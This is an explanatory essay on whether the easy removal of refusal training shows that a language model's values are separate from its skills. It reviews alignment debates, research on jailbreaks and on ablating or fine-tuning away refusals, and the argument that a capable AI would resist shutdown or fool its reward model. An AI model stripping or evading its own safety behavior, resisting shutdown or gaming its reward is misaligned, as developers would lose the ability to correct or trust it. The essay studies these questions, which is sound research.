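# Does the Easy Removal of Safety Behavior Show That Training Leaves an AI's Values Separate from Its Competence?

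## The coupling claim and the objection from removable safety training

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets both its abilities and its behavior from training. Its capability is what it can do when it tries, as measured by tests of knowledge, reasoning or task completion. Its value dispositions are stable tendencies to favor some outcomes or behavior over others across many situations, including those with no harmful request to refuse. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about how the two relate. Some accept the coupling claim, which is that a model trained on human data acquires competence and values together, so the values will last as the competence grows. Critics answer that anyone with access to a trained model can often remove its safety behavior quickly and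 cheaply, and that the model is about as skilled afterwards as before. If safety behavior can be removed so easily without much loss of skill, the critics reason, then training left the model's values separate from its competence.

How good that inference is depends on what training does to a model, and on what exactly a person strips out.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and large models have many billions of them. They start out random, so the network's output is noise at first.

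In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network a very large body of text, and the network repeatedly computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network ends up with some representation of grammar, chemistry and morals, though nobody programs them in, because they all help to predict what people write. For example, a network that can tell loyalty from betrayal will be better at continuing a novel than one that can't.

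The result, a base model, only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since web pages contain both. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same kind of training on a far smaller set of example conversations. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second network, the reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares the two networks to a student and a teacher, and warns that the student will in most circumstances exploit the teacher by earning high scores without doing what the scores were meant to reward. For mathematics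 and programming, developers can score answers with an automatic check, so post-training adds skill as well as changing how the model behaves toward users.

Refusal training is one part of post-training. Developers show the model requests for help with things like weapons, paired with replies that decline. They also reward the model for declining such requests and for helping with harmless ones. This adds a habit of refusing, but it is not designed to erase the large amount of information the base model already contained about weapons and about what people think of those who misuse them.

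A trained model processes every prompt with the same fixed weights, computing intermediate numbers, called activations, that vary with the prompt. At each stage, the activations form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which one property varies, such as whether the model is about to refuse. If h is the list of activations and r is a list of the same length that marks the direction, then the sum h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + … measures how far the model's current state lies along that direction.

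An outsider can interfere with a model's safety behavior at several points. Post-hoc removal means changing a finished model to get rid of a behavior, by editing its weights or activations or by training it briefly on other examples. A jailbreak is an input worded to get the model to comply with a request it would normally decline. It doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model. The forum arguments below mostly start from jailbreaks, and people then apply them to removal.

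### Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further

The pessimistic argument came first. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that some team would at some point get an AI that generalizes, meaning it performs well far outside the situations it was trained on. It would master fields like physics and bioengineering without needing explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expected that, at the same time, its good behavior would prove shallow and fail to carry over. He called this event the "sharp left turn" and summarized the general claim as "capabilities generalize further than alignment," a phrase both camps have argued over since.

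His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives left behind. It did this by giving them hunger and a liking for sex, which served fitness well while they had few other options. Humans later became able to understand fitness and pursue it deliberately, but they invented condoms instead. Their intelligence let them reach the moon, which selection had never prepared them for, while their behavior came to serve fitness less well than before.

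Soares explains the asymmetry with what he calls an attractor well. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, so systems from many starting points move toward the same competence. But the well doesn't determine what a system uses its competence for, and nothing comparable pulls that toward the developers' wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a companion argument that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. Competence also creates pressure against earlier training. A system that plans well can work out that a shutdown would interfere with nearly any plan, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown even if it was trained to accept it.

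Soares anticipated the evidence optimists would cite. He imagines a company that trains an AI in many simulated environments to follow objectives in plain English, to let designated characters remove it from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Soares thinks the company has learned very little. In his view, a model doing as well on moral questions as on other questions is not much evidence either way, because being able to answer them doesn't show what the model will pursue once it has more options.

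He admits that his position has the "inconvenient property" that people who are skeptical now will probably stay skeptical until it is too late, since most of the advance evidence he expects is already in. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so perhaps could systems that pass certain capability thresholds without a left turn, though he can't say in advance which thresholds. That leaves few ways to test so large a claim. This helps explain why removability, which a laboratory can at least measure, looks attractive as evidence.

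### The coupling reply

Several writers attacked the analogy. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution could only reward drives such as hunger and lust, whereas a language model's training data expose it to human values directly. Others think evolution did better than Soares allows. Steven Byrnes's review of both camps, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, summarizes essays by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that people still have children, most still want them, and the species has not died out.

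Beren Millidge went further and turned the slogan around. His 2024 essay has the title *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, and it grew out of a stray remark in a paper on RLHF, whose authors conjectured that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. If judging is easier than doing, Millidge thought, then Soares has the order backwards. He gives five reasons:

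1. Reward models are small and easy to train. Often a simple layer on top of the main network is enough, which suggests that the network already contains most of what it needs for judging outcomes. Language models can also tell ethical from unethical situations about as well as people do.
2. Uncertainty about values has a safe default. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and will generally do fine. Uncertainty about how to get something done has no such default, since the system has to explore in just the right way.
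3. Checking is easier than producing. Verifying a proof takes far less computation than finding one, and Millidge expects the same of judging a situation and bringing it about.
4. Human failures fit the pattern. People mostly fail because they don't know what they want or can't get it. They seldom fail because they take a bad outcome for a good one.
5. So does human development. Small children know very well when things are not going as they want, years before they can do much about it.

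On this view, values are fairly simple and people write about them a great deal, so a network that learns to predict text picks them up "mostly for free". Acting over long periods in a messy world is the hard part, and Millidge cited the struggles of AI agents as evidence. Agents have improved a great deal since he wrote that in 2024, but the rest of the argument does not depend on this evidence.

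Byrnes gives a good example of Millidge and Pope's point. He does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. People can have preferences about actions they don't know how to perform, so a model that absorbed human preferences could apply them to actions that neither it nor anyone else can yet perform.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "absorbed". All five reasons bear on whether a system can judge outcomes as humans would. But a system can make a moral judgment, a verdict that an act is right or wrong, without acting on it, and Soares had already said that he expects good moral judgment from systems that will later go wrong. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* gives the shortest version of the objection, which is that learning human values does not automatically make an AI adopt them as its targets. Millidge partly concedes this. He writes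 that he does not fully understand how developers instill values into the parts of a system that act from trained habit, without explicit planning, and that a system under training may find and exploit errors in its reward model. He makes a strong case that models will know what we value, but his claim that they will care about it is an extrapolation from that case.

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose tried to supply the missing piece. They argue that developers don't have to persuade a network, because they can read every weight and gradient descent directly changes whatever inside the network produced a bad output. No parent or government can do this to a person. Even if future systems think too fast for direct supervision, they write, "it will be easy to instill our values into an AI". *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes this passage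 and disputes it. Pope and Belrose argue that each controllable generation can then help control the next, and they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, objected that the reasoning depends on properties of current language models and fails if the most powerful systems learn in some other way. Belrose replied in the comments that the arguments hold for nearly any system whose developers directly optimize its internals. Byrnes's later review seems right to me that the wider dispute is about robustness. As the optimists say, an AI with a robust motive to be helpful would keep that motive in new situations. The pessimists doubt that the motive is robust enough to survive the ways an AI's own discoveries will change its ideas and options.

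### The objection from removal

Removability looks like a direct test of that robustness. In one forum thread, a participant defended Millidge's thesis and another replied that it was untrue in practice: "observe that models do not become suddenly useless after they're jailbroken". The same critic added that capability comes by default when a system learns to predict reality, and asked why predicting reality should produce preferences that are friendly to humans. Written out in full, and with removal in place of jailbreaks, the objection runs as follows:

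1. People can remove the safety behavior of a finished model cheaply.
2. The model's capability survives the removal.
3. So safety behavior and capability are separable.
4. So joint training did not couple the model's values to its capability. **(In dispute.)**
5. So growth in capability will leave the values behind. **(In dispute.)**

The first two premises are empirical, and both are at least roughly true of many models. Separability follows from them if "separable" means only that someone can remove the safety behavior and leave the competence.

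The argument first goes wrong at step 4, which replaces "safety behavior" with "values". People usually remove a model's tendency to decline certain requests, and a model might lose that tendency but keep most of its other preferences. The step also needs a fixed meaning for "couple", which has at least five senses in this debate, and removal can test only some of them.

In steps 1 to 3, the cause is an outsider who sets out to destroy a behavior, whereas in step 5 it is training that aims at something else and destroys the behavior as a side effect. A surgeon can remove a healthy kidney without harming the patient's eyesight, but this doesn't show that children lose kidneys as they grow. The critic can reply that if a very small change to the weights is enough to undo a disposition, a long training run, which changes them far more, might well undo it by accident. That is a fair reason for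 suspicion, but it is a conjecture about what later training does, and only experiments on later training can settle it.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a more recent post, makes a more careful case. It considers only flagrantly harmful requests, which the model can't plausibly have misunderstood. The model has read enough to know that people would condemn the answer. No human rater rewarded such answers in training, so the training signal was correct, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem. Yet jailbreakers keep succeeding. The post concludes that safety training taught models narrow substitutes for the rule "don't help people cause serious harm", which work on familiar inputs and fail on strange ones. If capable learners converged on human values, this rule should have been among the easiest to learn.

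This version of the argument is about how widely one trained rule applies, and it does not depend on the step from separability to coupling. It is hard to dismiss as an argument about the rule's scope, but we learn less from it about what a model does when nobody is trying to trick it.

### The early replies

The participant who had defended Millidge answered that the critic had misread the thesis. It held that learning human values is easier than learning to get things done in the world, not that skill depends on values, which would imply that a jailbroken model should become stupid. This reading of Millidge is correct, and it makes the critic's objection much weaker. But if values are merely easy to learn, they may be just as easy to lose, so anyone who wants to rely on them as capability grows needs a further argument that they will last.

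A different reply is that jailbreaks and removals are misuse, carried out by a human rather than the model, usually to get something the developer has forbidden. The distinction matters for policy, since keeping weights from people who would misuse them is a different job from giving a model good values. But it does not always hold. Participants in the same discussions pointed out that a model in training might learn to fool its reward model, that one AI agent might jailbreak another, and that an agent with a lasting goal would have some incentive to get around its own constraints.

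In the boldest version of the reply, Pope and Belrose had argued that the success of jailbreaks does not show that AIs are hard to control, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". The jailbreaker is a human who gets the output they want. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, commented under Byrnes's post that he did not really understand the point. He argued that if a developer wants a model that never produces racist text, for example, whatever the input, and a little adversarial pressure produces such text, then the developer has failed at alignment, even if the attacker has in a sense succeeded at it. Marks suspected that part of the cause was drives left over from pretraining, such as a pull toward plausible web text, and he counted removing them as part of the work of alignment.

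Marks has the stronger argument. The coupling claim requires the developer's values to hold on their own, and a model that any stranger can redirect does not have those values in that sense. Pope and Belrose are right that a jailbroken model is still obeying someone, and a model that obeys a stranger is less alarming than one with plans of its own.

Some of those who answered the jailbreaking post asked whose values were at stake. One commenter argued that a language model can produce many characters, and that the helpful assistant is only the default one. On this view, some jailbreaks bring out a different character and leave the assistant's values unchanged. Others tell the assistant a false story in which helping would be the decent thing to do, which could only work on something with a moral sense. Jeremy Andreoletti, defending the post, accepted much of this but replied that the safety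 of the whole system is what matters. He took jailbreaks as strong evidence that developers cannot yet make the assistant character dominate under attack, and as weaker evidence that the character itself has poor values. His conclusion seems about right, and it is much weaker than step 4.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* restates the optimists' case from the observed behavior of recent models. The biggest objection its author sees is that present systems may not yet be capable enough to show the failure that Soares predicted.

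### Two meanings of joint training

"Joint training" in step 4 can refer to two different procedures. In the strong sense, the same process shapes capability and values in the same network at the same time, so every batch of data or every reward affects both. In the weak sense, the same kind of process shapes them in the same network one after the other, first competence and then good behavior.

Most of the models in the removal studies went through the weak kind of joint training. They got most of their skills in pretraining, and developers added refusals at the end, with much less data. The skills already worked without the refusals, so that order gives no reason to expect the skills to depend on them. When someone removes the refusals and the skills remain, the network returns to something like its earlier state. That is decent evidence against coupling by the weak kind of joint training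 but poor evidence about the strong kind, which those studies mostly did not test.

The optimists' own argument complicates this, because the values that Millidge says a model gets for free come from pretraining. In pretraining, a network learns about chemistry and cruelty from the same text at the same time, which is joint training in the strong sense, at least for *knowledge* of values. Developers added the refusals later, by a different method. A removal experiment takes those refusals away, but counting refusals can't show whether it also affects anything the model learned in pretraining. The critics can reply that pretraining gave the model knowledge of human values but no attachment to them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports this reply by arguing that general capability lowers the training loss and alignment generally does not.

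The participant who defended Millidge proposed that developers write synthetic text that displays good values and add it early in training, before the model is capable of deception, so that its values and skills form together. Such a model would be a much fairer test of step 4 than one that learned to refuse only at the end of training.

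## What coupling can mean, and what removal can test

Even that experiment would need a definite claim to test, because people in this debate use "coupled" for at least five different things. Take a model that writes good software and also tells the user about its own mistakes. Someone who calls its honesty and its programming skill coupled might mean any of these:

1. Shared components: the network uses some of the same weights and activations for both. Whatever detects a bug while the model is coding also feeds into the sentence in which the model admits to it.
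2. Functional dependence: the skill needs the value. If the model stopped being honest about its errors it would program worse, perhaps because it would also stop looking for them.
3. Shared origin: the model picked up both from the same data, through the same process.
4. Preservation: if developers train the model further on harder programming and on nothing else, the honesty will still be there afterwards.
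5. Extension: if the model later learns to run a data center, it will report its mistakes there as well, although nobody trained it to.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Shared origin is about the model's past, shared components and functional dependence are about the finished network, and preservation and extension are about what happens later. The optimists need both preservation and extension, since they expect values to last as competence grows. A removal experiment changes a finished network and measures the skill that is left, so it tests functional dependence directly and the others indirectly at best.

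### What removal shows about the finished network

If a skill depends on a value, removing the value should damage the skill. So the critics are right that when someone removes a model's refusals and its exam scores barely change, those scores did not depend on the refusals.

The result covers only the behavior the person removed and the skills the test measured. Two equally skilled programmers, one who reports bugs and one who hides them, would get the same score on a multiple-choice exam, but their work would probably differ over six months on a project with colleagues. A value could therefore matter a good deal for long cooperative work without affecting scores on a short test.

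Removal is much weaker evidence about whether two functions share components. If a mechanic cuts the wire to a car's horn, the engine still starts, even though the horn and the starter run off the same battery. Two functions can share a part and still fail separately, as long as each also has some part of its own.

Safety behavior in language models seems hard to separate from general ability. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models that carry only safety. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the main directions of the difference, where safety should lie if it is separate. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful replies, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions.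 That part preserved more of the math gain, and more of the harm, than an equally large part chosen at random. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part of the weight change along the same directions, both harmfulness and math ability fell. They concluded that any change along these directions has a large effect, and that safety is entangled with general learning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) reaches a similar view and points out that a model must recognize a request as harmful before it can refuse it. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so these findings don't rule out a separate safety component with a more complicated structure.

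People can easily remove refusals from the same sort of models in which researchers fail to find a separate place for safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that easy removal reveals a separate component. Research on factual knowledge raises a similar doubt. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly and used a standard tracing method to estimate which layers stored each one. They then overwrote the facts by editing one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the estimate of where the fact was stored raised this to only 94.8%. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited place can control a behavior, but it may show very little about where the behavior comes from.

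Biologists and psychologists have long faced the same problem, because they often study a system by breaking parts of it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this method on the processor of an early Atari console, which engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the machine could still start three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher who did not know how chips work might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that one game needs at a point where the others do not.

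In neuropsychology, the argument is about dissociations, cases where brain damage destroys one ability and spares another. If a second patient shows the reverse pattern, the pair is a double dissociation, which many researchers used to take as proof of two separate mechanisms. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, damaged an artificial network that had learned to read words. Depending on the damage, the network lost mainly concrete words or mainly abstract ones, even though it had no module for either. The general explanation, according to *Commentary on Thomas*, is that a single system handles both categories, but items in one happen to rely more heavily on one part of it.

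Chater concludes that a double dissociation cannot serve as a rule for inferring modules. He adds that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint, because it rules out any theory that cannot reproduce it. The same reasoning applies to the removal studies. They rule out theories in which a model must lose its general competence when it stops refusing, but they are compatible with every theory in which it need not, including many in which values and skills share most of their mechanisms.

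### Origin, preservation and extension

How a network acquired two traits is a different question from how easily someone can later separate them. Researchers know from developers that most models learned refusals late in training, and would know this even if nobody had ever removed a refusal. Testing whether removal reveals anything about origin requires a case in which a single process taught a goal and a skill together.

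*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to run mazes by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 10 whenever it reached a piece of cheese. This was joint training in the strong sense, because the same signal shaped both the network's ability to find a way through and its pull toward the cheese. The researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with the cheese and for the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they then subtracted this difference from its activations while it was running, the network became much less likely to turn toward the cheese and often behaved as if none were there. So strongly joint training does not guarantee that a goal will be hard to suppress.

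Mini and colleagues report, however, that the subtraction often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. If that is all the edit did, it removed information that the goal needs but left the goal intact, just as a person who can't see the cake on the table still likes cake. The same doubt can arise about edits to language models.

The maze network also shows how extension can be tested without removing anything from the network. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region of the maze. The researchers then placed it anywhere in the maze and looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In many of the rest, it competently made its way to the corner instead. Its skill carried over to new mazes better than its goal did, which is a small example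 of the pattern Soares expects.

Preservation also needs its own test, in which developers train a model for a new capability and then check whether it still has the old disposition. An outsider sets out to destroy the disposition, whereas this training may strengthen it, weaken it or leave it unchanged. A simple numerical example makes it easier to see how loosely preservation is related to removal.

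### A toy model

The model below is an invented illustration with two adjustable quantities, and nobody has fitted it to a real network. Let c be the model's skill, v the strength of some value, and T the difficulty of the task. The capability loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = ½(c + a·v − T)² + ½k·v²

The first term is the penalty for missing the task's demand. The number a sets how much the value helps with the task. At a = 0 it doesn't help, and at a = 1 a unit of value helps as much as a unit of skill. The second term is how much the value hurts performance on the task, as when a model loses points because it declines a few legitimate questions. The number k sets the size of this effect.

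Suppose T = 2, v = 1, and the model meets the demand exactly, so c = 2 when a = 0 and c = 1 when a = 1. We can change this starting model in two separate ways. In one, an outsider sets v to 0 and leaves c alone. In the other, developers raise T to 4 and train on L by gradient descent, with no attention to v.

| Value helps (a) | Value costs (k) | Change in loss if someone sets v to 0 | What v does under further training |
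|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | stays at 1 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | rises to 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | decays to 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.45 | rises to about 1.8, then decays to 0 |

The last column follows from the slopes of L. Gradient descent changes the skill c at the rate T − c − a·v, which is the remaining shortfall, and the value v at the rate a·(T − c − a·v) − k·v. When a = 0, the shortfall has no effect on v, so v stays constant if k = 0 and shrinks steadily if k is positive, while c climbs to 4 by itself. When a = 1 and k = 0, c and v grow at the same rate, so each makes up half of the shortfall of 2 and rises from 1 to 2.

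The last row is unusual because v grows and then disappears. It grows fast at first because the shortfall of 2 easily outweighs the small penalty on v. Once the model nearly meets the demand, little pushes v up, and the penalty keeps pushing it down. Skill slowly replaces the value, until c is 4 and v is 0. A new arch would fall without its scaffolding, but builders take the scaffolding down once the mortar has set. A value whose removal would do a lot of damage today can disappear in the same way if training finds a substitute with a lower penalty.

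Removal can be easy or hard, and the value can last or disappear in the long run. All four combinations occur because the two outcomes depend on different parameters. Starting from v = 1, removal changes the loss by ½a² − ½k, which depends mostly on a. Whether the value lasts depends on k.

A critic could fairly answer that k does appear in that formula. If removing a value makes a model slightly better at its tasks, then the value was hurting performance, and further training may well weaken it. This is correct in the toy model, and looking for such an improvement is more useful than looking only for the absence of damage. But an improvement of 0.05 would be easy to miss in the noise of a real test, and even a change of exactly zero would not show whether the value will last, because a small benefit to performance can cancel a small harm. With k = 0.1 and a² = 0.1, removal changes the loss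 by 0 and the value still fades.

Suppose the developers, who have so far ignored the value, keep training it alongside the skill by adding a term ½m(v − 1)² that penalizes any departure from v = 1. In the third case (a = 0, k = 0.1), v then settles where the two pressures balance, at m/(m + k), which is 0.5 for m = 0.1 and 0.9 for m = 0.9. With the larger m, the developers can keep nine-tenths of the value through any amount of capability training. But this doesn't make the value any harder to remove. An outsider who later sets v from 0.9 to 0 sacrifices no capability, and even reduces the capability loss by about 0.04.

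The toy leaves out a great deal. It represents a value as one number, so it can't show a value narrowing or changing its content while staying strong. It includes no new situations, so it can't show extension. It starts with a finished model, so it can't show shared origin either. It also lets c and v be adjusted separately, whereas a real network has billions of weights that serve many purposes at once.

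That last simplification matters most for the first row, where v stays at exactly 1. People often use a geometric argument to defend a similar assumption about real networks. In a model with n weights, a step in a random direction puts only about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions. If 7,000 directions mattered for safety in a model with 7 billion weights, their share would be one part in a million, so training on an unrelated task should have almost no effect on safety.

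Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this is false reassurance. Training steps are not random, and the landscape they cross is curved. Even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions completely, the curvature can bend the path toward them. Under the paper's conditions, the drift into those directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. Damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and at that rate doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The result covers early training and rests on strong assumptions, including a starting model that already behaves ideally on every alignment skill, though they say weaker assumptions also suffice. It doesn't show that every value in every network will drift, but it does make "v stays at 1" an idealization. A real disposition that nobody is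 maintaining probably faces some pressure even when it doesn't interfere with the new task.

### How much cheap removal should change a belief

Easy removal can still be evidence about whether a value will survive further capability training without settling the question, and we can calculate how much it should change our estimate. Imagine 200 values in various models, of which 100 will survive that training and 100 won't. Someone who knows only this would give each one a 50% chance of surviving. Now suppose that 90 of the values that will survive are easy to remove, as are 95 of those that won't. A value that turns out to be easy to remove is then one of 185, of which 90 will survive, so its estimated chance of surviving falls from 50% to about 49%.

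The result changes a lot if the first number changes. If only 30 of the lasting values are easy to remove, along with 90 of the others, then 30 of the 120 easily removed values will last, and our confidence that such a value will last falls to 25%. The critics' inference needs numbers something like these, because it requires easy removal to be rare among values that last as well as common among values that get lost.

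That would be so if values lasted mainly because skills depended on them. In the toy model, a value can also last because nothing in later training pushes against it, or because developers keep training it. Removal is easy in both cases. Most current models learned their refusals last, so we would expect removal to be easy almost regardless of what later training will do. If "easy" has its usual meaning of a small loss of capability, the first pair looks much closer to the truth.

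Critics have a better case when they call removal "cheap" because it takes little effort, as they often do, such as a small change to the weights or a short training run. If that is enough, a long training run might do the same damage by accident, and the theory of Springer and colleagues describes how. So low effort should count more heavily against lasting values than low capability loss does. If 75% of lasting values and 95% of the others can be removed with little effort, belief that a value is lasting falls to 44%, which is a reasonable guess for refusals in current models. There is less evidence about broader dispositions.

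There is also more direct evidence about refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, picked to conflict as little as possible with safety, still complied with more than 52% of harmful test requests. If ordinary training can do this, it hardly matters how quickly an attacker could. However, this result is only about refusals, and nothing in the training was meant to maintain them.

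Further demonstrations of removal on similar models add less evidence than independent ones would. With the first pair of numbers, ten independent observations would lower belief to 37%. But removing refusals from ten models that developers trained in roughly the same way is nearly the same as repeating one observation ten times.

### Skills that an edit can remove

If easy removal showed that training had left something separate from the rest of a model's competence, that inference would apply to skills as well as values, and researchers have removed quite a few skills.

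Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough example in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They wanted to stop OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, from reciting passages of its training text word for word. Their method relies on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a given direction. Averaged over many inputs, curvature is high for directions that many inputs use and low for directions that serve one memorized passage, because those hardly matter for anything else. The researchers removed low-curvature directions from three of the later layers and kept the rest.

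On a set of passages that the model had recited almost perfectly, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which came from a different source, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit had some general cost, since the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The interesting part is what happened to abilities that nobody had targeted:

| Ability | Share of original score kept after the edit |
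|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text at hand | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The damage was sometimes very specific. On a hard exam called MMLU-Pro, the math score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score went from 26.1% to 26.3%. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned through every step as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for the rarer kinds of facts. It dropped by 78% on who runs a company but barely changed on a country's largest city.

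Merullo and colleagues infer from this that arithmetic and recall of facts rely on specialized, narrowly used directions in the weights, while logical reasoning relies on more widely shared ones. They offer this conclusion cautiously, and note that the model might also contain more delicate mechanisms for arithmetic that the edit disturbed. Their conclusion concerns how the finished network is organized. OLMo-2 learned both to add and to reason by predicting text, and nobody takes the result to show that it learned arithmetic separately and had it attached to its logic afterwards.

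Languages provide another example. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a second network to break down the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models into many candidate directions, and picked out those active mainly for one language. Removing the top two for a language made the models much worse at predicting text in that language and only slightly worse in others. But in some layers, removing the French directions also made the models worse at predicting Spanish, because one of them was among the top two for Spanish as well, while Japanese was almost unaffected. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) describes a similar overlap between Chinese and Japanese, which share about a quarter of the neurons specific to either.

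How much of a language these edits remove is less certain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing such directions in a small Llama model affected its prediction of text but did not reliably lower its scores on a reasoning task. According to *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), training on unrelated material can also restore factual knowledge that an edit seemed to erase, as the weights move back along the line on which the erasure had moved them. In such cases, the edit had suppressed the knowledge but left much of it in the network.

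The comparison with refusals is imperfect. About two-thirds of the mathematics score remained after removal, whereas a determined person can often remove nearly all of a model's refusals. Recitation is a closer match to refusals, but losing it matters little. Still, these examples are enough to refute the general rule that anything easy to remove must have been added separately.

A critic can accept all of this and still see a difference between arithmetic and honesty. Later training will keep rewarding correct sums, because they appear in a great deal of text and nearly all technical work, so a model that lost its arithmetic would soon relearn it. Later training may reward telling the user about a bug much less often, and may sometimes reward keeping quiet. This is a better argument than the one from removal, and it depends on what later training rewards, which nobody can find out by editing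 the finished model.

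## How refusal works as a step separate from recognizing harm

Removing safety behavior mostly removes refusals, so the argument from removal depends a good deal on what a refusal is. Experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download, suggest that these models first recognize that a request is harmful and then refuse it in a partly separate step. Sometimes they do one without the other. If refusals only expressed the model's recognition of harm, removing them would damage that recognition too.

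### From the request to the reply

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to break into a neighbor's house. Before the request reaches the network, software puts it into a chat template. The template adds the same few markers after every user's message to show where the message ends and where the reply should start.

The model processes this text in layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer adjusts the activations of every token. A token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so the model can use the whole request only from its last token onward. "How do I break", for example, could be the start of a question about a bad habit. At the last token, the activations already differ between harmful and harmless requests.

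The markers that come next mean little in themselves, but the network computes activations for them too, and by the last marker those activations largely reflect whether it is about to refuse. The network then produces the reply one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. Once the reply has begun with "I cannot", it is far more likely to continue with an explanation of why not than with a guide to picking locks.

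### Telling harmfulness and refusal apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) supplied much of the evidence for the middle of this sequence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They started from the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal, in the chat models they tested, depends largely on a single direction. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so in ordinary cases a signal for "this is harmful" looks just like a signal for "decline this", and researchers had often assumed that the direction represents harmfulness.

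Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at mistakes. Chat models answer some harmful requests, and they also refuse some harmless ones that contain an alarming word. Llama 3, for example, declined to explain how to "strangle options", which is a way of trading in financial markets. The researchers took three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and calculated, for each layer, the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored the mistakes by

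s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

Here h is the list of activations for the request, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A positive s means the request looks more like the harmful requests the model refused.

At the last token of the request, the grouping followed harmfulness. Harmful requests mostly scored as harmful even when the model went on to answer them, and harmless ones mostly scored as harmless even when it went on to refuse. At the last marker before the reply, requests were grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse them, whether or not they were harmful. In Llama 2, this second pattern appeared only in the later layers. The markers also seem to help produce the refusal. When the researchers left out those that follow the request, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful requests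 instead of 96%.

Models differ in how often they recognize harm and answer anyway. A simple detector that used only the score at the end of the request caught 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Those two models may have answered many of the harmful requests because they failed to recognize the harm. Some of the misses may also come from the detector's cutoff of zero, which the researchers chose for simplicity.

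Fine-tuning separated the two properties more cleanly. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, it complied with new harmful requests, but its harmfulness scores for them hardly changed. The training had mostly broken the link between recognizing harm and refusing. The experiment doesn't show whether the model still favored good outcomes.

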